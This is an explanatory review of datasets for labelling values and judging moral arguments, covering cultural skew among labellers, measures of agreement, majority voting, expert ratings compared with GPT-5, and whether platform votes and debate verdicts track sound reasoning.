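The later tests used 20 broader value categories, which are easier to predict. The models tested included a fine-tuned Llama-2-7B language model and a 12-model ensemble that had won a public competition on the dataset.

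| Material | Baseline | BERT | Fine-tuned Llama-2-7B | Winning ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main test set | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Zhihu | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| Nahj al-Balagha | 0.13 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| The New York Times | 0.15 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.25 |

The ensemble's drop from 0.56 on the main test set to 0.34 on the Nahj al-Balagha is not a reliable measure of cultural distance, because all three trained models did worst on an American newspaper. Genre seems to matter at least as much as culture, because the conclusions in the newspaper's editorials average 20 words, compared with fewer than six in the IBM material, and the articles are all about one subject. Labels are also rarer in the Islamic texts, which lowers F1 for any method. In a crude comparison with the baseline, the ensemble did 2.6 times as well on the Islamic texts and 2.2 times as well on the main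 test set. The Zhihu score is probably slightly inflated, because competitors could use that material to tune their systems. On the main data, the ensemble scored 0.71 in validation but 0.56 in the test.

Kiesel and colleagues call their results first evidence that value detection could work across cultures. But the same pool of American labellers supplied the answers counted as correct for every source. A classifier that has learned the labellers' habits will therefore score well on texts from other countries, even where the labellers misread them.

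### Who decided which values were there

For each value, labellers had to imagine someone making the argument and decide whether the value might be why that person thought the outcome good. Kiesel and colleagues accepted only workers located in the USA, to make sure their English was good enough, and selected 27 of them for most of the work. For the new arguments in Touché23-ValueEval, Mirzakhmedova and colleagues went back to the same group, and 13 returned.

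Both teams describe the labellers as Western and warn that the labellers might misinterpret values in texts from other cultures. The teams inferred "Western" from location, the only personal information they gathered, so some of the 27 may have grown up outside the West.

The labels for the Nahj al-Balagha, texts that Islamic tradition attributes to Ali ibn Abi Talib, one of Islam's early leaders, show why the warning matters. The final labels attach the value "be holding religious faith" to only 10% of the arguments and "be respecting traditions" to none. "Be just" appears in 2.5%, compared with 25% of the IBM arguments. These figures may be low because the researchers happened to extract practical advice. It may also matter that labels describe the reason an argument gives, while the conclusions in this material often name a value too, which confused some labellers. Or the American labellers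 may have missed appeals that a Muslim reader would have noticed.

An expert on values from the research team reviewed 727 difficult arguments from the whole dataset. This review should have removed some plain mistakes, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. Asking Muslim readers to label the same 279 arguments would help, because only the labellers would change, but neither team did this.

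Even Western labellers differ in how they read an argument. *Will Annotators Disagree?* (Homayounirad, Liscio and colleagues, 2025) cites an argument that a multi-party system "would bring many new and fresh ideas into the forefront". One labeller connected it with universalism, and another with achievement and personal security. The published dataset merges such answers into one label.

Researchers who reuse a corpus can narrow it further. To reduce computation, Homayounirad and colleagues used only the eight most common value categories and the four labellers whose work overlapped most. This design is reasonable for studying disagreement, but it leaves out tradition and humility, so the study has no results on either value even though its source corpus includes Islamic texts.

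Kiesel and colleagues say that their samples do not represent the cultures they come from and are meant to test how robust classifiers are. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues say the same of theirs. In their figures, 30% of the Zhihu arguments appeal to a stable society and none to freedom of thought, compared with 19% and 12% of the IBM arguments. The Zhihu figures describe how Americans read 100 arguments about 12 conclusions in English, and are not a finding about China.

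### How far the Schwartz scheme answers the objection

Both teams defend their method by pointing out that their list of values comes from the work of the psychologist Shalom Schwartz and was not an American invention made for these studies. Schwartz derived the values from needs that he considered universal to individuals and societies. He arranged them in a circle, where neighbouring values, such as tradition and conformity, tend to go together and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. Openness to change is opposite conservation, and concern for oneself is opposite concern for others. Researchers have tested the scheme across cultures for decades.

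Researchers need a shared list of values to compare an argument from Zhihu with one from an American crowdworker. Kiesel and colleagues also matched 41 of their 54 values to the World Values Survey. The survey has data on people's priorities in 51 territories, so researchers can check whether the values in a set of arguments resemble those that people in the region report.

But the cross-cultural tests mainly measure how people rate values for themselves, whereas the labellers have to tell when a text appeals to a value. People in Iran and Ohio could both recognise humility as a value and place it near tradition, and someone in Ohio could still miss an appeal to humility in an Iranian text.

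The list of values in these corpora also differs slightly from the one Schwartz tested. Kiesel and colleagues compared Schwartz's values and three other lists with a sample of their arguments, and added nine values. They also created a category, "universalism: objectivity", for being logical and having an objective view. To find gaps, they invited labellers to propose missing values, received 48 descriptions, and judged that existing values already covered most of them. This was a sensible check, but people in the USA carried it out on arguments that were 95% American. Values that are hard to express in the existing list would be unlikely to come up.

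### What translation does to a moral argument

Several of the Chinese arguments mention the "996 overtime system", which means working from nine in the morning to nine in the evening, six days a week. The phrase is easy to translate, but an American labeller who saw only the number would not know what the argument was about, so Kiesel and colleagues added an explanation.

An explanation can tell readers that 996 means working from 9 a.m. to 9 p.m. six days a week, but perhaps not what people associate with it. The labels are supposed to record whether a complaint about 996 appeals to health, family, fairness or obedience to labour law. That depends on how people in China argue about it, and a short note won't convey much of that. Translation probably does less damage to a plain factual claim, such as that austerity reduces a deficit.

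The researchers also changed the Zhihu answers before translating them. They picked out and rephrased each answer's main points, which could remove its tone, hesitations and examples. They then translated these points by machine and corrected the result by hand.

For the Islamic material, the team worked from Farsi translations of Arabic originals. Software produced English drafts, which native Farsi speakers reviewed. The team first extracted 302 statements, 181 verbatim and 121 distilled from longer passages. The researchers also reworded a few statements to oppose the conclusion, so that the arguments would not all support it. One item in the dataset opposes giving to the poor in secret, on the grounds that open giving encourages others. A model that trains on this item as an "Islamic argument" may be learning from the original text, a translator's choice or a researcher's reversal.

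Kiesel and colleagues doubt that machine translation with manual checking will be good enough for future datasets. Collecting and labelling arguments in their original language would avoid translation, and researchers have already used Chinese competitive debates to test language models. But comparing across languages would be harder, because labellers in different languages would no longer be judging the same text.

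### Asking volunteers in other countries

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang and colleagues, 2023) studied the labeller skew another way, by having different people label the same items. The items came from Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of everyday moral rules and judgments that Maxwell Forbes and colleagues released in 2020. The dataset draws on the Reddit forums r/AmItheAsshole and r/confessions, the American advice column Dear Abby and a collection of short everyday stories. Its original labellers were mostly white, college-educated American women in their thirties.

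Santy and colleagues selected 300 items that were likely to divide opinion and posted them on LabintheWild, a website where unpaid volunteers take part in experiments to learn how their answers compare with other people's. For this task, 612 volunteers gave 11,294 judgments of how acceptable an action was. On average, women rated "telling a woman what to do" as bad and men rated it as okay. Christians rated going to church to practise your religion as good, while people of no religion rated it as okay.

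The researchers averaged each group's answers to each item and calculated the correlation between these averages and the dataset's labels. They did the same for Delphi, a model trained on crowdworkers' moral judgments, and for GPT-4. A correlation of 1 means two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Judgments | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
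|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking countries | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian countries | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic countries | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African and Islamic countries | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
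| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

There are similar gaps by education, race and gender. The correlation with Social Chemistry was 0.74 for people with a college education and 0.56 for those who had not reached high school. It was 0.73 for white volunteers, 0.61 for Black volunteers and 0.59 for Native Americans. Non-binary people's answers matched the dataset and both models less well than men's or women's did.

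Santy and colleagues conclude that datasets and models are closest to Western, white, college-educated and younger people, but "Western" is too broad for these results. The judgments of volunteers from Confucian countries matched Social Chemistry about as well as those of volunteers from English-speaking countries, and better than those of volunteers from Protestant or Catholic Europe. Delphi's judgments were closest to those of the Baltic group, and correlated slightly more with those of Muslims (0.59) than with those of Christians (0.55).

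The uneven group sizes are a more serious difficulty. English speakers' countries supplied about 28 judgments per item, and Latin America fewer than one. An average of 28 answers is much steadier than one person's answer, and random variation lowers a correlation. A standard correction from psychology gives the size of the effect:

measured correlation = true correlation × √(kα ÷ (1 + (k − 1)α))

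Here k is the number of answers per item, and α is Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance level. Suppose two groups both have a true correlation of 0.78 with the dataset and an alpha of 0.5. If one group has 28 answers per item and the other has one, their measured correlations will be 0.77 and 0.55. This difference is almost exactly the gap in the table between English-speaking countries and African and Islamic ones.

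Group size can't fully explain the differences in score, since the tiny Baltic group scored 0.73. But volunteers averaged 18 judgments each, which implies about eight people in the Baltic group and about 15 in the Latin American one. With so few people, neither the Baltic group's high score nor the Latin American group's low one is much evidence about its region.

The comparison by native language is more reliable because both groups are large. Native English speakers' answers had a correlation of 0.76 with Social Chemistry, compared with 0.62 for other volunteers' answers. The same correction, using the agreement that Santy and colleagues report for each group, removes about a third of this gap. Some of the remaining gap could come from volunteers misunderstanding the English sentences rather than holding different moral views.

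The volunteers were also a selected group who had internet access, could read English and chose to take part, so the true differences between countries may be larger than the measured ones. They all judged situations from the same mostly American sources, so the study can show that people in Cairo disagree with a label, but not whether they would have asked about different situations.

### Models and American norms

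In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models on 400 rules of thumb from Social Chemistry, 100 of them from r/AmItheAsshole. When Forbes and colleagues built the dataset, they collected 50 answers to each rule from a pool of 100 people. Labellers estimated how many people would agree with the rule, choosing from five options ranging from under 1% to over 90%, rather than saying whether they agreed themselves.

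The researchers numbered the options from 0 to 4 and measured how far each model's answer was from each group's most common answer. If most people over 50 chose "75%–90%" and a model chose "50%", the distance was 1. Nine of the 11 models were closest to people aged 18 to 29, and the other two were closest to people in their thirties. All 11 were closest to people who had never married and had no children.

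The income result is weaker than the paper's summary suggests. Eight models were closest to people earning $75,000 to $100,000, which Galarnyk and colleagues describe as a tilt towards the wealthy. But GPT-4o and both Gemini models were closest to people earning under $30,000. With only 100 labellers, each income bracket contains few people, so one or two can change its most common answer.

The wording of the prompt also had a large effect. On the r/AmItheAsshole rules, the average distance for the smallest Llama model was 0.81 with a plain prompt, 2.45 when the researchers added descriptions of the options, and 1.12 when they put the same descriptions in a table. The models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

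Galarnyk and colleagues acknowledge that all 100 labellers lived in the USA. Their study therefore compares models with younger and older Americans, or richer and poorer ones, but does not test how well any model judges what people in another country would consider normal.

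## How far do people agree when they label moral arguments?

The crowdworkers who did most of the value labelling for Webis-ArgValues-22 read the same instructions and passed the same checks, but often disagreed about which values an argument appealed to. If careful readers split two to one on a label, a model that gives the minority label is not clearly wrong.

### Agreement beyond chance

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items on which labellers gave the same answer. It is misleading when a label is rare. In the American test set that Kiesel and colleagues used, only about 8% of the possible value labels apply, so a labeller who answered "no" to every question would match about 92% of the final labels.

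Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ expected disagreement)

Expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from the full set would differ. An alpha of 0 therefore means that labellers agree no more than they would by chance.

Suppose two labellers judge whether each of ten arguments appeals to security. Both say yes to one argument and no to seven. They disagree on the other two, with each labeller saying yes once. Raw agreement is 80%, so observed disagreement is 0.2. Of the 20 labels, 4 are yes and 16 are no. Two labels drawn at random from the 20 would differ with probability (4/20 × 16/19) + (16/20 × 4/19) = 0.337, which is the disagreement expected by chance. Krippendorff's alpha is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 0.337, or about 0.41.

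If the same two people had both said yes to four arguments, both said no to four, and again disagreed on two, raw agreement would still be 80%, but alpha would be 0.62, because agreement by chance is less likely when yes and no are equally common.

### Impact votes and quality ratings

For Kialo's impact votes, Durmus and colleagues used a form of raw agreement, the share of a claim's votes that go to its most popular grade. One claim in the torture debate has 90 votes, 30 of them for its most popular grade, "no impact", so its agreement is 33%. About 15,000 claims in the corpus have at least five votes.

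| Votes in the most popular grade | Claims, five grades | Claims, three merged grades |
|---|---|---|
| over 50% | 7,304 (49%) | 10,848 (72%) |
| over 60% | 4,329 (29%) | 7,386 (49%) |
| over 70% | 2,195 (15%) | 4,412 (29%) |
| over 80% | 840 (6%) | 2,068 (14%) |

Durmus and colleagues suggest that agreement rises after merging because users find it hard to tell "high" from "very high", or "low" from "no impact". That may be true, but merging grades would raise agreement even among people voting at random. Some claims would also pass the 60% threshold by chance. If users had voted at random, choosing each of the three merged grades as often as it actually occurs, about 18% of claims with exactly five votes would have passed. About half of all the claims did pass, so the votes do carry information. But the experiments use only that half, so a model's score doesn't show how it would do on claims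 that Kialo's users disagreed about.

Crowdworkers can disagree substantially about an argument that gets a high quality score. If eight of ten equally reliable workers approve an argument, the formula that Gretz and colleagues used gives it a score of 0.8, but 16 of the 45 possible pairs of workers (36%) disagree. At a score of 0.5, 25 pairs (56%) disagree. The value corpora accepted IBM arguments with scores as low as 0.5, so they can include some that split the raters evenly.

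Raters may also differ because "quality" covers several things. *Automatic Argument Quality Assessment* (2019) describes an earlier IBM collection of 5,300 arguments, in which raters judged whether an argument would work as it stood in a persuasive speech. The researchers expected raters answering this question to favor concise phrasing and penalize typing errors. One rater could therefore reject a sound argument for its spelling while another accepted it.

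Other argument quality datasets vary widely in how many people rate each item. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025), a survey of these datasets, lists one in which up to ten undergraduates, from a pool of 108, rated each argument. Another contains 513 speeches from a European deliberative poll, each rated by one or two experts. Agreement can't be measured for the speeches that only one expert rated.

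### Value and moral-foundation labels

Kiesel and colleagues had three crowdworkers label each argument for 54 values and measured an average alpha of 0.49. Mirzakhmedova and colleagues report an overall alpha of 0.41 for the 4,780 arguments in the later expansion. Agreement may have dropped because some of the new texts were longer and came from less familiar sources, but an average across values and an overall figure are not strictly comparable.

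If labellers mark a value in 8% of arguments, with an alpha of 0.49, two labellers will give the same answer more than 92% of the time, mostly because both say no. But when one says the value is there, the other will agree only about 53% of the time, or 46% with an alpha of 0.41.

Kiesel and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to the large number of values. Labellers spent an average of 2 minutes 40 seconds on each argument, or about three seconds per value, and sometimes confused one value with another despite having descriptions of them.

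A shorter list of labels does seem to increase agreement. In *Argument Harvesting Using Chatbots* (2018), participants assigned one of eight values to each argument. Average agreement in three groups of participants was between 63% and 68%. When the researchers merged the eight values into three broad families, agreement rose to between 81% and 86%. Some of that rise is an automatic result of merging, as it is with Kialo's merged grades.

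Moral foundations theory has an even shorter list, of five categories, but a shorter list helps only if people can tell the categories apart. According to Kiesel and colleagues, when Kobbe and others tried to classify arguments by foundation in 2020, the human labellers agreed poorly because the foundations are vague.

### Why values are hard to label

Most arguments don't name the value they rest on. One argument in the corpus is that "anyone who commits a crime should be prosecuted", even if they felt forced to commit it. Two values on the list fit this argument. The speaker might think prosecution is good because people should behave properly, a value about conduct, or because it is good to have a safe country, a value about outcomes.

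Labellers also have to decide how many values to mark, because one value can lead to another. For example, a safe country helps keep society stable, and a stable society makes life more comfortable. The instructions told labellers that one to five values were typical and that they should avoid marking more than ten. Since a value only had to be a possible justification, one labeller could mark a single value and another could mark five, even if they understood the argument in the same way.

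### Error, ambiguity and moral disagreement

Labellers can disagree because somebody was careless, because the text has more than one reasonable reading, or because they hold different moral views. A two-to-one split in the data file looks the same in all three cases.

Careless errors are common in paid online work. Kiesel and colleagues rejected 154 pieces of work (5%) at the trial stage because the workers had ignored the instructions. People can usually correct a careless error by looking at the item again.

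A second look doesn't help when the text is ambiguous, as with the argument about prosecution, but more context might. If the speaker had just been talking about burglary rates, it would be better to read the argument as being about a safe country.

Labellers who agree on what a text means can still disagree morally. In principle, this shouldn't affect value labels much, because labellers are identifying the speaker's reasons, not giving their own. A person who cares nothing for tradition can still recognise an appeal to it, though perhaps less readily. Moral disagreement should matter much more when labellers have to say whether something is acceptable.

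Lo, Araque and colleagues (2025), in *That is Unacceptable*, asked both sorts of question about the same texts. Their 57 labellers were students, activists and researchers, and the texts were YouTube comments about celebrity scandals, so the results may not carry over to debate platforms. Alpha was 0.501 for whether a comment attacked the celebrity, defended them or was neutral, but only 0.222 for how morally unacceptable the comment was.

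Lo and colleagues used a questionnaire about moral outlook to sort the labellers into two groups. The 16 people in the smaller group cared more about loyalty, authority and purity than the other 41 did. On a scale from 1 (totally acceptable) to 4 (totally unacceptable), both groups gave the comments an average of 2.03. But the smaller group was harsher on comments about the television host Ellen DeGeneres (2.27 against 2.05) and more lenient on comments about the influencer Andrew Tate (1.66 against 1.78). The differences and the groups are both small, but the results suggest that some of the disagreement is moral and depends on the case, and that an overall average would hide it.

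### What a majority vote removes

Most datasets publish one label per item, usually the majority's. Majority voting works well against careless errors. If three labellers each mislabel 10% of items, independently of one another, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%.

When a text is ambiguous, a majority vote keeps the reading that most of the labellers preferred and discards the evidence of any other reading. Three other labellers might have produced the opposite label.

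Majority voting does the most damage when labellers disagree for moral reasons. Suppose 30% of labellers hold a minority view that changes their answer to some questions. On those questions, they will form the majority in 21.6% of random groups of three, and the resulting labels will be unexplained exceptions in a model's training data. In groups of eleven, they will form the majority only 7.8% of the time. Adding labellers is the usual way to reduce errors, but it also removes more of the minority view from the data.

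Weighting the labellers can add to the problem. IBM's reliability weights and MACE, which Kiesel and colleagues used to merge their value labels, both estimate each labeller's reliability from the pattern of answers. These methods are good at finding people who click at random, but they can also give low weight to a labeller who regularly notices appeals to religious duty that the others miss.

The best reason to keep every labeller's answer is that researchers can still calculate a majority later, whereas they can't recover individual answers from a majority label. A count such as "seven yes, three no" is better than a single label, but it doesn't show whether the same three people dissent every time. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* notes that at least one quality dataset offers only such counts. If each answer carries an anonymous labeller number, researchers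 can check whether someone dissents at random, which probably indicates carelessness, or mainly on a topic such as authority, which probably indicates a different outlook.

Keeping every answer also keeps the mistakes, so researchers still have to decide which disagreements to take seriously. To explain patterns in the answers, they need to know about the labellers' backgrounds or moral views as well as their ID numbers. Of this background information, the two value corpora recorded only location.

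### Predicting where labellers will disagree

In 2025, Homayounirad and colleagues tested whether a model could find divisive arguments from the text alone. They used Touché23-ValueEval, the only dataset they knew of with several people's value labels for each argument, and took four labellers' original answers on eight value categories. They counted an argument as "subjective" for a value if the labellers didn't all give the same answer.

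One approach to predicting disagreement was to train models to predict each labeller's answers, then flag an argument when the predictions differed. Another was to train a model directly on whether the labellers had disagreed. The best indirect version had an F1 score of 0.36, worse than the 0.51 for random guessing. The direct approach reached 0.71 with BERT and 0.80 with Llama-3.1-8B, a larger language model.

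The indirect approach probably failed because it needs several accurate predictions at once. A model that is only fairly good at predicting each person will often miss the one dissenting answer that makes an argument divisive. The comparison may also overstate the direct approach's advantage, because the team could balance the data for that approach by adding paraphrases of examples from the rarer class. They couldn't do this for the indirect approach, where each argument has labels for several values.

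A score of 0.80 is good enough for a research team to use the model to decide how many answers to collect, such as three for most arguments and ten for those it flags. Homayounirad and colleagues suggest that moderators of public consultations could also use such a model to see where participants might misunderstand one another. But the model was trained on disagreements among four particular labellers, and its predictions don't show why they disagreed. The researchers acknowledge that their data mixes real differences with noise.

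Their explanation of which values divide people is less convincing. They argue that achievement is more subjective than universalism because it depends more on personal experience and goals. But agreement was only "fair" for both achievement and universal concern when they measured it with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for chance much as alpha does. Labellers also marked achievement far more often (2,948 times, against 1,669 for universal concern), and a more common label gives people more chances to disagree. The difference in disagreement may therefore have little to do with the values themselves.

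### Experts rating philosophical arguments

Crowdworkers who spend three seconds on a question will make mistakes that experts with more time might avoid. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains 951 critiques of 442 short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, politics and AI safety. Language models wrote about half the critiques. Six people supplied 1,458 ratings, usually spending 5 to 15 minutes on a short text and its critique.

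The researchers chose questions that have no known answer and no agreed method for finding one, such as whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory. Their thesis is that people can agree on how good an argument is even when they can't agree on the conclusion, especially if they can see what the argument is responding to. The raters therefore scored each critique from 0 to 1 on separate questions:

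- **Centrality:** how much would it hurt the text if the claims under attack were false?
- **Strength:** how far does the critique refute those claims?
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true?
- **Clarity:** can a careful reader work out what it means?

Other scores cover irrelevant material, keeping to a single issue and overall quality. Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the text's case that a critique refutes. A critique that scores 0.5 on both refutes a quarter of the case.

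One example is an argument that supposedly derives a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, so Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. Two critiques both conclude that the argument fails, but only the second gives a good reason. The first is that the premise about Bertie already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it full marks for centrality but between 0 and 0.1 for strength, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The second is that the moral claim is hidden in the premise that all her beliefs are true, and the experts gave it 1 for strength.

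### Before and after discussion

To see how far the experts agreed, Cooper and colleagues took 52 random critiques of 19 texts. Four people rated all of the critiques, and two others rated some. They first rated the critiques independently, then spent seven or eight hours in two meetings, where they could revise their scores. They were told to change a score only in response to a reason, not just because others disagreed.

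The researchers measured the distance between two sets of ratings like this, provided the critique was reasonably clear:

distance = 0.5 × gap in overall score + 0.2 × gap in (centrality × strength) + 0.1 × gap in correctness + 0.1 × gap in clarity + 0.05 × gap in each of the two minor scores

Distances between ratings run from 0 (identical) to 1. The experts' average distances from the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards.

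Some of the early disagreement came from mistakes. Emery Cooper, who rated almost the whole dataset, rechecked most of her scores before the meetings, and her distance from the final average fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She could also see language models' ratings while rechecking, but felt they helped much less than the second look did. Large gaps between correctness scores often arose because raters had misjudged by eye how much of a critique was true, and they usually settled these quickly. Other gaps came from different readings of the text or different standards for how much detail a critique needs.

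After the meetings, only three disagreements of more than 0.3 remained. In one, the raters had read the material differently and found each other's readings implausible.

Another critique concerned the claim that poverty doesn't make people less free, only less able to use their freedom. It compares a person born without legs with one whose government removes their legs at birth. Both live with the same limits, so it seems odd to call only one of them unfree. Cooper gave it 0.35 overall and Caspar Oesterheld gave it 0.78. Across all the scores, the distance between the two raters is about 0.40. They differed over how compelling the comparison was, and further discussion may not have changed that.

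The remaining disagreement was about a proposal to make every district match the country's ethnic proportions, by moving households if necessary. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. Overall scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether the proposal already accounted for this obvious objection.

### Are arguments easier to rate than conclusions?

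The results give the thesis some support. The raters largely agreed on the strength of one critique even though they held opposite views on whether its conclusion was correct. They also agreed fairly well before the meetings, when nobody could have been giving in to the group.

But the people in the study who rated the arguments did not also rate the conclusions on the same scale, before and after the same amount of discussion, so it is impossible to say how much easier arguments are to rate than conclusions.

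The raters were also few and had much in common. Most of them had built the dataset together, and they knew one another's work. One of the texts they rated was a blog post by Oesterheld. People who share a field and a rubric may agree because they have learned the same standards for a good argument. Cooper and colleagues accept that different raters might have produced different results. A harder test would use raters who had never met and who held different moral views, such as Catholic moral theologians and utilitarians.

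Arguments are also not always easy to separate from conclusions. One text in the dataset compares choosing a deaf embryo with deafening a newborn baby. One critique of this comparison is that choosing an embryo harms nobody, because the child would not otherwise have existed. The rater has to decide whether to score the critique on its initial appeal or to consider the known objections to that view of harm. Considering those objections means taking a position on a disputed theory.

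### How close GPT-5 came to the experts

The researchers also had language models rate the critiques. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, did best by this measure. The table gives average distances from Cooper's first ratings, on the critiques that each of the other experts also rated.

| Expert | Critiques | Expert's distance | GPT-5's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
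| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

On the 52 critiques that the experts discussed, GPT-5's distance from their final average was 0.169, well above the distance for the experts' own first scores. The comparison slightly favors the experts, because the average includes each expert's scores and the discussions did not include GPT-5.

Like raw agreement, the distance measure doesn't correct for chance. Most critiques in the dataset are poor, with an average overall score slightly above 0.3, so a rater could do reasonably well by giving every critique a low score. Cooper and colleagues therefore also tested whether models could rank critiques of the same text correctly, with larger penalties for confusing a very good critique with a very bad one. GPT-5's average penalty was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random scores, so it was clearly doing more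 than giving every critique a low score.

These results date from September 2025. Newer models usually did better than older ones from the same company, so the best models of late 2026 are probably closer to the experts than GPT-5 was. As models get closer, the experts' own disagreements will make further improvement harder to measure. Cooper and colleagues therefore plan to have more critiques rated twice and to add harder arguments.

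## Do votes and verdicts measure good moral reasoning?

Expert rating is slow, so researchers often use platform users' votes to identify good arguments. Whether this works depends on what "good" means. *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020) uses an expert scheme with three main dimensions. An argument is cogent if its premises are acceptable, relevant and sufficient for the conclusion. It is effective if it persuades, and reasonable if it helps people settle the issue, which includes addressing the other side's arguments. Votes and other platform signals mostly record effectiveness, but sound moral reasoning needs cogency and reasonableness.

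### Impact votes

Kialo's impact votes, which rate how much a claim affects the claim above it, are more often high than low. In Durmus and colleagues' counts, 46% are "high" or "very high" and 29% are "low" or "no impact". This may be because most claims on Kialo are strong, or because users vote on claims that impress them and skip the rest.

Visibility probably affects votes too. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (2019) distinguishes position bias (votes depend on where an item stands on the page), social influence bias (early votes affect later ones) and reputation bias (votes depend on who wrote it). Nobody seems to have measured these on Kialo. *Counterfactual Voting Adjustment for Quality Assessment and Fairer Voting in Online Platforms* (2025) proposes a correction for position and earlier votes, which estimates how people would have voted on the same text, averaged over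 other positions and vote histories. To use it, a researcher must know what each voter saw at the time, which vote totals don't show. The method also assumes that nothing except the text affects both its position and its votes. An influx of users from one political community could break that assumption by both pushing a claim up the page and voting for it.

To tell whether voters were recognising sound reasoning, a researcher with corrected votes would still have to ask them whether they think the claim is true and where they stand on the thesis.

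### Deltas

A delta records one person's report that a reply changed their view, and a small concession can be enough. *The Diversity of Argument-Making in the Wild* (2022) describes a thread in which the poster gave deltas to three replies, one of which suggested that a distinction would be difficult to define clearly. That is a fair objection to a proposed rule, but someone could accept it and still keep the moral conviction behind the rule.

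A reply's timing has a large effect on whether it earns a delta. Tan and colleagues found that, in posts with at least ten challengers, the first two were three times as likely to earn a delta as the tenth. The pattern held among first-time participants, so skilled regulars arriving early don't fully explain it. If sound replies earned deltas twice as often as unsound ones posted at the same point in a thread, an unsound reply from the first challenger would still be 1.5 times as likely to earn one as a sound reply from the tenth.

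Length also helps predict which replies win. When Tan and colleagues paired a winning reply with a similar losing one, a program using only word counts picked the winner 60% of the time, or 66% when it counted everything the challenger wrote in the exchange. Longer replies may contain more reasons, so this doesn't necessarily make the verdicts a worse measure of reasoning. But length alone can also wear down or impress a poster.

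There is some evidence that deltas depend on a reply's content. Winning replies used calmer language, had more links and shared fewer content words with the original post. With both replies cut to the same length, word counts no longer predicted the winner, but measures of shared vocabulary still did about 64% of the time. New words often bring new points, as a good reply should, but these measures don't distinguish good points from bad ones. A better test of soundness would compare replies of similar length and timing, and use the original poster's explanation to find out which premise they gave up.

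### Wins on debate.org

debate.org is the best place to study prior belief, thanks to its detailed user profiles. Durmus and Cardie tried to predict individual voters' choices. They took debates between a liberal and a conservative, or an atheist and a Christian, and kept only voters who shared one debater's ideology. Simple statistical models then made predictions from the voter's beliefs, from features of the text such as length and politeness, or from both.

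| Debates | Outcome to predict | Baseline | Voter's beliefs | Text | Both | Highest possible score from text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | who got more points | 50.9% | 80.4% | 59.6% | 81.8% | 75.4% |
| All topics, liberal against conservative | who got more points | 51.8% | 74.0% | 56.9% | 75.2% | 74.5% |
| Religion | who changed the voter's stance | 56.1% | 65.4% | 65.4% | 66.4% | 92.9% |
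| All topics, atheist against Christian | who changed the voter's stance | 57.3% | 63.0% | 61.0% | 65.7% | 95.8% |

The last column needs explaining. A model that sees only the text has to make the same prediction for every voter in a debate, so even a perfect one would be wrong about anyone who votes against the majority. In political debates, that limits its accuracy to 75.4%. Someone who hadn't read the debates and assumed that liberals vote for liberals and conservatives for conservatives would be right 80.4% of the time.

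Durmus and Cardie conclude that voters' prior beliefs matter more than the debaters' language. This is convincing for the points voters award in political debates, but much less so for changes in voters' stance. In religious debates, beliefs and text predicted those changes equally well. The text features, such as counts of exclamation marks and polite phrases, were also too crude to detect a good argument. Voters could see the debaters' profiles too, so some may have favored debaters whose views they shared.

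People whose votes follow their prior beliefs may still be reasoning carefully. Someone who believes that a fetus has a right to life will find an argument from that premise stronger than someone who doesn't. But their votes reflect the premises they already held, and the winner may depend on which side had more voters.

*The Moral Debater* (2022) reports a similar effect among six people who ranked morally framed arguments. Their agreement, measured by Kendall's W, where 1 means identical rankings, was 0.29 overall, 0.35 among liberals and 0.51 among conservatives. This comparison is weaker than it looks because random rankings give an average W of 1 divided by the number of raters, which is 0.17 for six people and 0.33 for three. If the group was evenly split, agreement among the liberals was barely above chance.

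Kornilova and colleagues found a way to separate an argument's general appeal from the voter's leanings. They borrowed a model from educational testing:

P(voter favours argument) = σ(leaning × polarity − difficulty), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−x)

Polarity is how strongly an argument divides people by leaning, and difficulty is how hard it is for the argument to win anyone's vote. Suppose a conservative has a leaning of +1 and a liberal has −1. An argument with polarity 2 and difficulty 0 wins the conservative's vote 88% of the time and the liberal's 12%. An argument with polarity 0 and difficulty −1 wins either vote 73% of the time. In a conservative crowd, a plain vote count would rank the first argument higher, although the second appeals to both sides.

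A simpler version, tested on New York Times editorials, predicted whether an editorial had any effect on a given reader. Its accuracy was 66.2% using only information about the reader and 75.4% when the text was added, so the writing mattered as well as the audience. Low difficulty is probably the closest thing to a quality score that such votes can provide, but a fallacy that persuades both liberals and conservatives would also score well.

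Because most debates drew few votes, some researchers keep only those with a clear winner. *Exploring the Role of Argument Structure in Online Debate Persuasion* (2020) drops ties and one-vote margins, leaving 2,606 debates, and *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) requires a margin of more than two votes. Their results may not hold for close debates.

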